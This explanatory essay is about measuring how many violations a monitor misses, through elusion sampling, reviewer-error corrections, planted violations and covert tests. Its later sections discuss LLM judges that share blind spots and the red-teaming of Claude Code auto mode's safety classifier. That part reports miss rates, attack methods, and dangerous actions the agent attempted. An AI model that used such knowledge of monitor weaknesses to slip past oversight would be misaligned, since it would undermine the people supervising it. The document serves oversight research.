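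The test took six months, involved eight people and cost almost half a million dollars. Few organisations would repeat that for a routine check. Blair returned to the method a decade later in *STAIRS redux* (1996), which discusses how the method reduces five types of uncertainty in estimates of recall.

### Elusion tests

US lawyers now often use a cheaper check called an elusion test. After searching its files, a party reviews a random sample of the "null set", the documents it does not plan to hand over. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant.

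The alternative is to sample the whole archive and see what share of the relevant documents the search found. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) says the sample must contain about 400 relevant documents to keep the error to at most five percentage points. If 1% of the archive is relevant, reviewers must read about 40,000 documents to find that many. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, cites this workload as one reason elusion tests are replacing other methods.

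An elusion test saves work because the party already knows how many relevant documents it found and only has to estimate the misses. For an equally precise estimate, an elusion sample needs roughly *R* times as many cases as a sample of the whole archive, where *R* is the recall. This would save the organisation about 90% of the work in world B but only 20% in world A, because misses are so rare there.

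In the 2018 case *City of Rockford*, a court required an elusion test even though the parties had agreed on a simple keyword search. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports that the court considered the test's burden reasonable and proportionate.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. Parties may agree to stop searching if the rate falls below a benchmark such as 2%. In world B, the elusion rate is 0.72%, so a monitor that misses nine violations out of ten would pass. Adding irrelevant files to the null set lowers the rate further without changing the number of misses. To estimate the share of relevant documents missed, the parties have to multiply the rate by the size of the null set and compare the result with the number of relevant documents found.

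In a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 of the documents its searches had not returned (the null set) and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro estimated in a 2023 ruling, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, that about 530 relevant documents remained among the 662,502 in the null set. Because the estimate rests on only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents from the searches. If those were all the relevant documents the searches had found, 530 misses would mean a recall of about 9%, despite the low elusion rate.

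O2COOL then proposed another search term, which retrieved 28 more documents, all of them relevant. None had been in the sample, and Favro treated this as a reason to doubt the test. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the null set, so it had about a 90% chance of containing none of the 28. The sample had correctly indicated that many relevant documents were missing, although the rate of 0.08% looked negligible. Favro also warned that such a low rate could mislead, and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search.

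Elusion tests usually assume that the verdicts on the retrieved documents are correct. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* argues that this assumption can lead to overestimates of recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already accepted or rejected.

### Prevalence on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall, because wrongly removing a post interferes with freedom of expression and missing a harmful one may leave people exposed to discrimination. Accuracy in the literal sense, the share of decisions that are correct, would hide both kinds of error. In the running example, that share is 99.9% in world A and 99.2% in world B.

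In one demonstration, a keyword filter screened 1.7 million news comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. It removed 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, but its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, was only 33%. Sampling the comments it left in place could provide an estimate of that recall. If the sample estimated the number of toxic comments left to within 20%, the recall estimate would fall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

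To reduce the number of labels, Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to score the remaining comments, divided them by score into equal-sized groups, and sampled from each group. The classifier only sorts the comments and a person labels the sampled ones, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. With the best settings, the method needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling.

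They then estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed in six Reddit communities, using 400 labelled comments from each. Estimated recall was 9.9% in r/politics, 12.9% in r/AskReddit and 83.6% in r/legaladvice. These are upper estimates, because the records of removed comments were incomplete and the calculation treats every removal as a personal attack. That assumption probably matters most in r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many off-topic comments.

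The published 95% intervals are only a few percentage points wide, which is hard to reconcile with so few labels. In r/legaladvice, the estimated attack rate of 1.5% corresponds to six attacks among the 400 comments. If the labellers had found three or ten instead, which could easily happen by chance, estimated recall would have been 91% or 75%. Estimating that community's attack rate to within 20% would take about 5,000 labels, according to the same study. The large gap between r/politics and r/legaladvice would still be clear with wider intervals, but the smaller differences between communities might not be.

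Several platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Snap, publish the prevalence of violations in what users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures it every day. The paper defines prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, so a violating post counts more the more views it gets.

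Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small positive number that keeps every viewed item eligible. A language model then labels the sampled items, with human checks on its work, and the calculation weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Ignoring ε, the number of views cancels out and each item counts in inverse proportion to its score. A violation with a score of 0.001 therefore counts 500 times as much as one with a score of 0.5, but if both had the same number of views, it is also only 1/500 as likely to enter the sample. Because ε is smaller than the lowest score, it does little to increase the chance of sampling low-scoring violations.

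In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each area. Dobi and colleagues calculate that this is enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in weekly prevalence. They note that this is a best case, because real day-to-day fluctuations are not independent.

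The researchers also used a simulation to test how strongly the sample should favour high scores. With 10,000 draws from a population in which 0.5% of items were violations, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The sample was then only as informative as about 100 equally weighted items, because a few low-scoring items carried most of the weight in the estimate. When the researchers made the scores less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

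Pinterest keeps the prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can judge the sampling design but not the level of harm. Prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, which suggests that user reports are a poor substitute for sampling.

Wei and colleagues point out that a platform can get from prevalence to recall by combining the number of violations it removed with an estimate of the number that remained. To measure recall by views, the platform would also need to estimate how many people would have seen the removed posts.

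### Cost, privacy and harm

Cost is the most common reason for not checking unflagged cases. In the running example, 3,740 checks are almost twice the reviewers' present work, and nearly all of them will find nothing. Wei and colleagues also treat cost as a legal question, because an overly expensive reporting duty could disproportionately restrict a company's freedom to do business. An organisation can spread the checks over a year, at about 310 a month, if it only needs the year's average recall, but a sudden failure in November would barely change that average. Automated labelling can also save money. Dobi and colleagues report that it cut the cost per label by about 95%, although even a low rate of false positives can severely distort the estimate when violations are rare.

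Random checks also expose the activity of people who have done nothing suspicious. If 1,000 of a million unflagged actions are sampled, each has a 0.1% chance of review, but someone who took 1,000 of those actions has a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed. Random tax audits raise the same objection. Dobi and colleagues say that Pinterest's labelling uses the content and its metadata but not users' identities, and that the company restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. These measures suit published posts better than private messages or medical notes, where the content may identify the person and reading it is an intrusion. Sampling by score reduces the number of checks, but directs more of them at people whose harmless behaviour looks suspicious.

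An organisation can measure a monitor's misses without letting any extra harm happen, because the unflagged actions would have gone ahead anyway and reviewers can examine them afterwards. Measuring a guard's false alarms can require letting harm happen, as with the blocked payments. An organisation can test a new guard without changing any outcomes by running it in shadow mode, in which it blocks nothing.

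An organisation also has to decide what to do when a reviewer finds a miss. Pinterest uses its labels only for measurement and does not act on them against individual posts or users, although recurring patterns can inform later enforcement. This may leave up a post that the company has just identified as a violation. An organisation could instead record the verdict and then remove the post or reverse the payment without biasing that sample's estimate. If it also trains the monitor on the misses it found, it needs a new sample to measure the retrained monitor, which may have learned to recognise those particular cases.

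A review the next day comes too late for harms that cannot be reversed. The organisation could hold the sampled actions until someone has checked them, which would delay about one action in a thousand. This would prevent harm from the missed cases in the sample, but not from those among the other 997,000 actions.

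## When the reviewer also makes mistakes

A random sample of unflagged cases gives a sound estimate of recall only if reviewers judge the cases correctly. Reviewers can overlook a violation or mistake a harmless case for one. Almost all unflagged cases are harmless, so even if reviewers very rarely make the second mistake, the harmless cases counted as misses can outnumber the real misses.

### False alarms among rare misses

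Suppose a reviewer checks all 998,000 unflagged actions, recognises 90% of the violations and mistakes 0.1% of the harmless actions for violations. Suppose also that the verdicts on the 2,000 flagged actions are still always right.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 200 | 7,200 |
| Misses the reviewer recognises | 180 | 6,480 |
| Harmless actions wrongly condemned | 998 | 991 |
| Misses reported | 1,178 | 7,471 |
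| True recall | 80% | 10% |
| Measured recall | 40% | 9.7% |

The reviewer is right about 99.9% of the actions, but 85% of the misses reported in world A are false, and measured recall is half the true recall. A larger sample does not help, because real and false misses both grow in proportion to its size. The same error rates have little effect in world B, so mistaking harmless actions for bad ones distorts the figures most when the monitor is good.

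Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest's measurements. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Missing 10% of violations, however, lowers the estimate by only 10%. Pinterest therefore adjusts its labelling model's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping recall acceptable.

### A second look at the apparent misses

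The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second reviewer check every case that the first reviewer judged to be a miss. In world A, the second reviewer would check 1,178 actions instead of 998,000. If the second reviewer has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently, they would confirm 162 of the 180 real misses and about one of the 998 false ones. The organisation would then estimate recall at 83%, close to the true 80%.

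However, two reviewers may well make the same mistakes. Dobi and colleagues found that their labelling model's false alarms were mostly borderline content and rarely plainly harmless, so a second reviewer could easily get them wrong too. If the second reviewer repeated a fifth of the first reviewer's false alarms, about 200 would remain and measured recall would be 69%.

A second look also cannot recover the 20 misses that the first reviewer overlooked, because it covers only the cases that reviewer flagged. This is the same problem as checking only the monitor's alarms. If the first reviewer had recognised just 10% of the violations, a perfect second look would confirm 20 misses and put recall at 98%. Estimating how many violations the reviewer overlooked requires rechecking a random sample of the cases the reviewer passed.

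### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works for any labeller with known error rates. Let *p* be the true share of violations among the cases reviewed, *r* the reviewer's recall, *f* the reviewer's false-alarm rate and *q* the share of cases that the reviewer condemns. The condemned cases are the violations that the reviewer recognises plus the harmless cases that the reviewer gets wrong:

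*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In world A, *q* is 0.118%, so *p* is (0.00118 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.02%. That is 200 of the 998,000 unflagged actions, which is the correct number.

The formula requires accurate values for both *r* and *f*, and a reviewer who does better than chance, so that *r* is larger than *f*. At low prevalence, its estimate is extremely sensitive to *f*.

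| False-alarm rate assumed in world A | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 422 | 65% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 200 | 80% |
| 0.12% | −22 | Impossible |

Measuring *f* to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 harmless cases with trustworthy labels. An organisation with trustworthy labels for that many random unflagged actions could count the misses among them directly. An error in *r* matters much less. If the organisation assumed *r* was 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate 225 misses and a recall of 78%.

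Both rates must also describe how the reviewer performs on the cases in the sample. Testing the reviewer on clear-cut examples will usually overstate that performance. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure their labelling model's error rates on human-checked items from the same sampling design as the main estimate. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, and apply the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In world A, *f* is 85% of the measured rate.

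### A gate that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares automated quality checks on an AI ordering agent with human review of the same conversations. The agent takes food and drink orders, here for a coffee brand in Singapore. Software generated the test conversations, which were in English and Mandarin and mostly had five to nine customer turns. A language-model judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. A separate gate decided whether the conversation passed. Human reviewers read the full transcripts, including the agent's calls to other software, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

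In the first batch, people found nine such patterns and the automated system had caught two of them, a recall of 22%. With only nine patterns, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. Pooling several batches gives about 18%, which is where the title comes from. In another batch, of 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing and human review confirmed 23 defects.

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot give a useful estimate from that second result. When *q* is zero, the formula gives −*f* / (*r* − *f*), which is zero or less however many defects there are. If the gate had flagged 10% of conversations with a recall of 20%, the corrected rate would have been 50% with no false alarms and 33% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Zhang and colleagues treat such figures as rough illustrations because they measured recall on patterns rather than individual turns and did not measure the false-alarm rate.

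The zero describes the gate, not the judge model's ability to notice defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, and it never used the judge's scores. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations that had passed the gate. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice because its scoring form had no suitable category. The notes don't establish the judge's recall either, because Zhang and colleagues sorted them by keyword and did not compare them with human verdicts.

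The human count is probably too low as well. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect.

### Shared blind spots

The Rogan–Gladen correction can also fail when a reviewer is good at recognising violations in general but bad at recognising the ones the monitor missed. Suppose that 7,000 of the 7,200 misses in world B are of a type the monitor's designers never thought of. Two reviewers check the unflagged actions, and neither mistakes a harmless action for a violation. The first has nothing in common with the monitor and recognises 90% of every type of violation. The second resembles the monitor and recognises 90% of the familiar types but only 1% of the unfamiliar one.

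| | True number | Found by independent reviewer | Found by similar reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses of familiar types | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Misses of the unfamiliar type | 7,000 | 6,300 | 70 |
| All misses | 7,200 | 6,480 | 250 |
| Recall of the monitor | 10% | 11% | 76% |

If the 800 violations that the monitor caught are all of familiar types, both reviewers would score 90% when tested on them. Using that figure in the Rogan–Gladen formula changes the second reviewer's estimate only from 76% to 74%.

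A reviewer can resemble the monitor because both use the same language model, follow the same instructions or see the same evidence. Using a model from another company may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two AI responses. Each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges each err on 8% of cases, each would err on about 60% of the cases the other got wrong. Across all six leading models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three models from Google (0.40).

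Adding more such reviewers therefore provides little new information. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, or 1.4 for these three. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss for nine judges from seven model families. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models (which anyone can download). But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so none of them could count rare misses on its own.

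Violations that the monitor misses with high confidence are especially worrying, because they have the lowest scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models graded written work that a cheaper model had confidently misgraded. They repeated its wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), while chance would give about 50%.

The evidence on models that check their own work is mixed. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though they weren't told whose answer it was. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, had three models judge the same answers and found almost no such effect. The model that wrote an answer caught errors at a rate 0.5 percentage points lower than the other two, with an interval from 2.7 lower to 1.7 higher.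 But Selvam and Ghosh had caused those errors by giving the writing model altered source passages. Because the errors did not come from the model's own misconceptions, there was less reason to expect it to repeat them as a judge.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured shared misses directly. It made true statements false by changing a number or a name, then asked three small language models whether each statement was true. Among the false statements that a stronger model could detect, 15.9% of those with a wrong number were accepted by all three models, 3.1 times the rate expected if the models' errors were independent. For wrong names, the share was 3.1%, 18 times the expected rate.

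When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text, there were no longer any false statements that all three accepted. The majority verdict had rejected around 40% of true statements without the reference, and with it rejected none. A reviewer may therefore gain more from having evidence that the monitor lacks than from being a different model. For an AI agent's actions, this evidence might be the state of a database after the agent reports success.

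New evidence can also distract a reviewer. A majority of the three models wrongly accepted 42 of 300 self-contradictory statements when given a reference, but only 4 without one. On a set of scientific claims, the reference again eliminated the unanimous misses, but the models' individual misses remained somewhat correlated.

Some studies find less overlap. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), all seven models tested failed together on only 0.24% of legal claims. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. That may still be more than chance. If two reviewers each erred independently on 10% of cases, both would be wrong on about 5% of the cases that at least one got wrong. Because overlap varies so much between tasks, an organisation has to measure it on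 its own cases.

### People searching for rare violations

Human reviewers may share fewer blind spots with an automated monitor, but they miss a larger share of cases when cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered images. In similar experiments since then, making targets rarer has raised the share that people miss from about 10% to 30% or 40%, although the targets were no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

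Experts also miss a larger share of cases when those cases are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Similarly, players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

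In the running example, violations make up 40% of the flagged actions but only 0.02% of the unflagged ones in world A. A reviewer's recall on flagged actions is therefore a poor guide to their recall on unflagged ones. Suppose reviewers recognise 27% of the monitor's misses, but the organisation corrects its count as if they recognised 92%. It would estimate 59 misses instead of 200, and put the monitor's recall at 93%.

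*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. That reluctance usually reduces false alarms too, which partly helps when counting rare misses. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%.

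The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one remedy, inserting short periods with many targets and feedback, raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Looking again also has limits. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people who saw the same image twice missed the same target both times almost twice as often as expected by chance.

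An organisation could shuffle flagged and unflagged actions into one queue without telling reviewers which are which. With 2,000 flagged actions and a random 10,000 unflagged ones from world A, about 7% of the queue would be violations. Mixing the actions might keep reviewers more alert, and hiding the flags would stop them from assuming that an unflagged action is harmless.

### Prediction-powered inference

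Expert labels are expensive and machine labels are cheap but less reliable. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small number of the first with a large number of the second. A machine labels every case, and experts label a random sample of the same cases. The sample shows how far the machine's labels are off on average:

estimated *p* = share of all cases the machine condemns + average of (expert label − machine label) in the sample

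Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless case. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method does not need separate values of *r* and *f*, because the sample measures the net effect of both kinds of error. If the expert labels are right and the sample is random, the estimate is correct on average, however many errors the machine makes.

Inaccurate machine labels can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose a language model with the error rates from the start of this section, a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, labels all 998,000 unflagged actions, and experts label a random 10,000 of them.

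| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of misses | 200 | 7,200 |
| Typical error using expert labels alone | 140 | 840 |
| Typical error using both kinds of label | 320 | 410 |

The machine labels halve the error in world B but more than double it in world A, because there the machine makes about 1,020 mistakes in a population with only 200 violations. Estimating the effect of those mistakes is harder than estimating the number of violations directly. Later versions of the method avoid most of this increase in error by giving unhelpful machine labels less weight.

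In world A, the organisation would do better to have experts check all 1,178 actions that the machine marked as misses and use the other 8,822 checks on a random sample of the rest. The first group would contain 180 real misses. The sample would probably contain none, in which case the rule of three would put the remaining misses at no more than about 340 and the monitor's recall at 61% or higher.

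Prediction-powered inference can correct for the misses that a machine reviewer overlooks if experts label a large enough random sample. Suppose the machine in world B is the reviewer that resembles the monitor and finds only 250 of the 7,200 misses. A random sample of 10,000 actions would include about 70 of the unfamiliar type, and the experts' labels would bring the estimate to around 7,200. A random sample of 100 would have a 50% chance of including none of that type, and the estimate would then leave out nearly all of the 7,200 misses.

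The method cannot correct the experts' mistakes because it treats their labels as correct. If the experts also failed to recognise the unfamiliar type, their labels would agree with the machine's, and the organisation would report a recall of about 76% when the true figure is 10%.

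## Testing a monitor with planted violations

An organisation that plants violations itself already knows what they are, so no reviewer has to find them or judge them. It creates *S* cases that the monitor ought to flag, mixes them into the ordinary traffic, and counts the number *s* that the monitor flags. The monitor's recall on the planted cases is *s*/*S*. If it catches real violations at the same rate, and reviewers have confirmed *n* real ones, then

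estimated total violations = *n* × *S* / *s*

Suppose the organisation in the running example plants 100 violations and the monitor flags 80 of them. The 800 confirmed violations would then be about 80% of the total, which gives an estimate of 800 / 0.8 = 1,000 violations, including 200 misses, as in world A. If the monitor flagged only 10 of the planted violations, the estimate would be 8,000 violations, as in world B.

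Software engineers call this method error seeding and usually credit it to Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM in the 1970s. Someone inserts known bugs into a program before the testers start work. If the testers find 40 of 50 seeded bugs and 120 real ones, the program probably had about 150 real bugs, about 30 of which remain.

### How many violations to plant

The precision of the estimate depends on how many violations are planted, not on how rare real ones are. The table shows 95% intervals for a monitor that catches 80% of planted violations, and the total number of violations each interval implies in the running example.

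| Planted | Caught | Recall | Total violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 850 to 1,630 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 920 to 1,130 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% | 970 to 1,030 |

In world A, reviewers would have to check about 71,000 random unflagged actions to estimate recall as precisely as they could with 100 planted violations. If the monitor caught all 100, its miss rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

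Collecting 100 real violations is much harder. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners that search the records of AI test runs for signs that the test itself was faulty. They calculated that about 100 verified faults would let them estimate a recall of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If 10% of the records contained a fault, people would have to read about 1,000 records to find that many. The researchers gave human reviewers a sample with extra flagged records, but still struggled to reach 100. Recall for one scanner for broken tools was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. They planted faults while developing the scanners, but measured recall only on natural ones.

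Planting can also account for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers recognise only 90% of the violations that the monitor flags. In world A, they would confirm 720 real violations and, if they didn't know which cases were planted, 72 of the 100 plants. The formula again gives 720 × 100 / 72 = 1,000. The organisation has to remove the plants from its ordinary records afterwards and make sure that any plant the monitor misses does no harm.

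### When planted and real violations differ

The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the monitor catches planted and real violations equally often. If it does not, the error is

estimated total / true total = recall on real violations / recall on planted violations

Plants that are too easy to catch therefore make the estimate too low. Suppose again that 7,000 of the 8,000 violations in world B are of an unfamiliar type that the monitor never catches, and that it catches 800 of the other 1,000. An organisation that modelled its plants on familiar violations would see the monitor catch about 80 out of 100, as in world A, and would estimate 1,000 violations when there are 8,000. Planting copies of the 800 confirmed violations would make the estimate even lower, since the monitor would presumably flag all of them again.

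The mix of planted violations also matters. Suppose world A has 800 password leaks, of which the monitor catches 720, and 200 harmful deletions, of which it catches 80. If an organisation planted 50 of each, the monitor would catch 45 leaks and 20 deletions. Pooling them gives a recall of 65% and an estimate of about 1,230 violations. Calculating each type separately gives the right answer, because 720 / 0.9 is 800 and 80 / 0.4 is 200. But a type that nobody planted and the monitor never caught adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is.

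Planted violations can also be too hard to catch. Testers who try hard to beat a monitor may produce violations that it catches less often than ordinary ones, and the formula will then overestimate the number of misses. Such a test is still useful for finding weaknesses, and its miss rate may be realistic if real violators try just as hard.

Estimating missed cases from planted violations assumes that the monitor misses real violations at the same rate as planted ones. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases can help check this assumption. If the monitor misses real violations much more often, the sample would contain far more of them than the estimate predicts.

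### Airport checkpoints

Airports plant violations in two ways. The cheaper way is to have software add the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag and record whether the screener reports it. Airports can do this often enough to compare screeners or types of threat. Because no real object passes through the checkpoint, the method tests only whether screeners recognise a threat on a screen. The added images also make threats appear more often, which may keep screeners more alert and raise the recall that the airport is trying to measure.

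In the other kind of test, a person tries to carry a banned item through the checkpoint. Undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security did this at dozens of airports, posing as passengers with mock explosives or banned weapons. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that they got through in 67 of 70 tests. Government officials confirmed the figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015). The checkpoints' recall was therefore about 4%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 12%.

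The office of the department's inspector general, John Roth, ran the tests. He told Congress that the testers had no "specialized background or training", according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*. Skilled attackers would presumably have done at least as well. Defense Daily reported that Roth also said the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had obtained very similar results in its own covert tests.

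*Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* (Roth, 2016), a testimony to Congress, listed eight covert testing audits since 2004. The 2015 audit covered the screeners and the target-recognition software they used. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Roth's investigators had tested eight airports and blamed technology, procedures and human error for the failures. The leaked result came from "dozens" of airports, so it is unclear whether it came from the same tests.

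The covert tests measured the whole checkpoint, including failures that an inserted X-ray image would not reveal. But the recall they measured would be a poor guide to how many weapons passengers carry. If screeners found 1,000 guns in a year, dividing by the recall of 3/70 would suggest that passengers had brought about 23,000. Many of those passengers may have forgotten that a gun was in their bag, and screeners probably catch a larger share of these guns than of the ones testers hide. The true total would then be lower.

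### An AI guard with many miss rates

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve most of these actions. In auto mode, software approves or blocks them instead, so auto mode is a guard. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode allows actions that only read information, edits to files inside the user's project, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. A classifier based on a language model judges the rest, including commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions.

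The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower step rechecks what it flags. Used alone, the filter missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages, the miss rate rose to 17%, but the share of ordinary actions blocked fell to 0.4%.

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. The last column of the table shows how many real violations the guard would have missed at each rate if it had caught 800.

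| Violations in the test | Number | Miss rate | Misses per 800 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 50 |
| Outside firm's synthetic attacks, after changes to the guard | Not published | 7% | 60 |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | 100 |
| Outside firm's synthetic attacks, before the changes | Not published | 12% | 110 |
| Real actions that people had noticed | 52 | 17% | 160 |
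| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70% | 1,900 |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 142 | 81% | 3,400 |

Anthropic also changed the classifier between some of these tests, which may explain part of the variation. But most of it probably comes from how each test obtained its violations.

### Real actions and synthetic leaks

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 dangerous actions that Claude attempted in Anthropic employees' real sessions. With so few actions, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", and the actions are more realistic than invented ones. However, the set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to notice the same conspicuous actions, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

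Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these 52 actions, so the result may be better than it would be on new actions. The rate excludes dangerous actions that auto mode would have allowed without consulting the classifier.

Anthropic generated the 1,000 data leaks artificially. The interval around 5.7% is narrow, at about 4% to 7%, but that doesn't show that the leaks are representative. They cover only one type of harm, and sending private data to an outside address is usually wrong whatever the user asked for. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user, and a set of only data leaks contains few such cases.

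### Commands shown to 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test that compared the guard with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's actions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

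The testers rejected the planted command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%, and missed 11%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it had allowed. Both caught the same 137 commands, and this overlap could be used to estimate the total if the number of planted commands were unknown. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

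In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone can't show whether they are careless, because most prompts are probably for harmless actions. The vendor planted a command that everyone ought to reject, which let it measure how often people missed one. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Their 13.6% may understate how careful developers are.

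The main limitation of this test of the guard is that the commands were clearly dangerous, so it leaves out the doubtful cases that caused most of the real misses. It also covers only commands, which normally go to the classifier, and not file edits inside the project.

Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If the 1,053 results were independent, the miss rate would be between about 9% and 13%. But if there were only 20 commands, and auto mode gave nearly the same verdict on each command every time, it would have missed about two of the 20, and its miss rate on other commands of this kind could be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

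### An outside firm's attacks

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the guard in a two-week pilot. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists three methods: inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, running existing benchmarks for monitors, and simulating agents that try to cause harm. It does not give miss rates, but Anthropic does. After Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and Apollo tested it again.

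The second test included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped with more than the attacks Apollo had shared.

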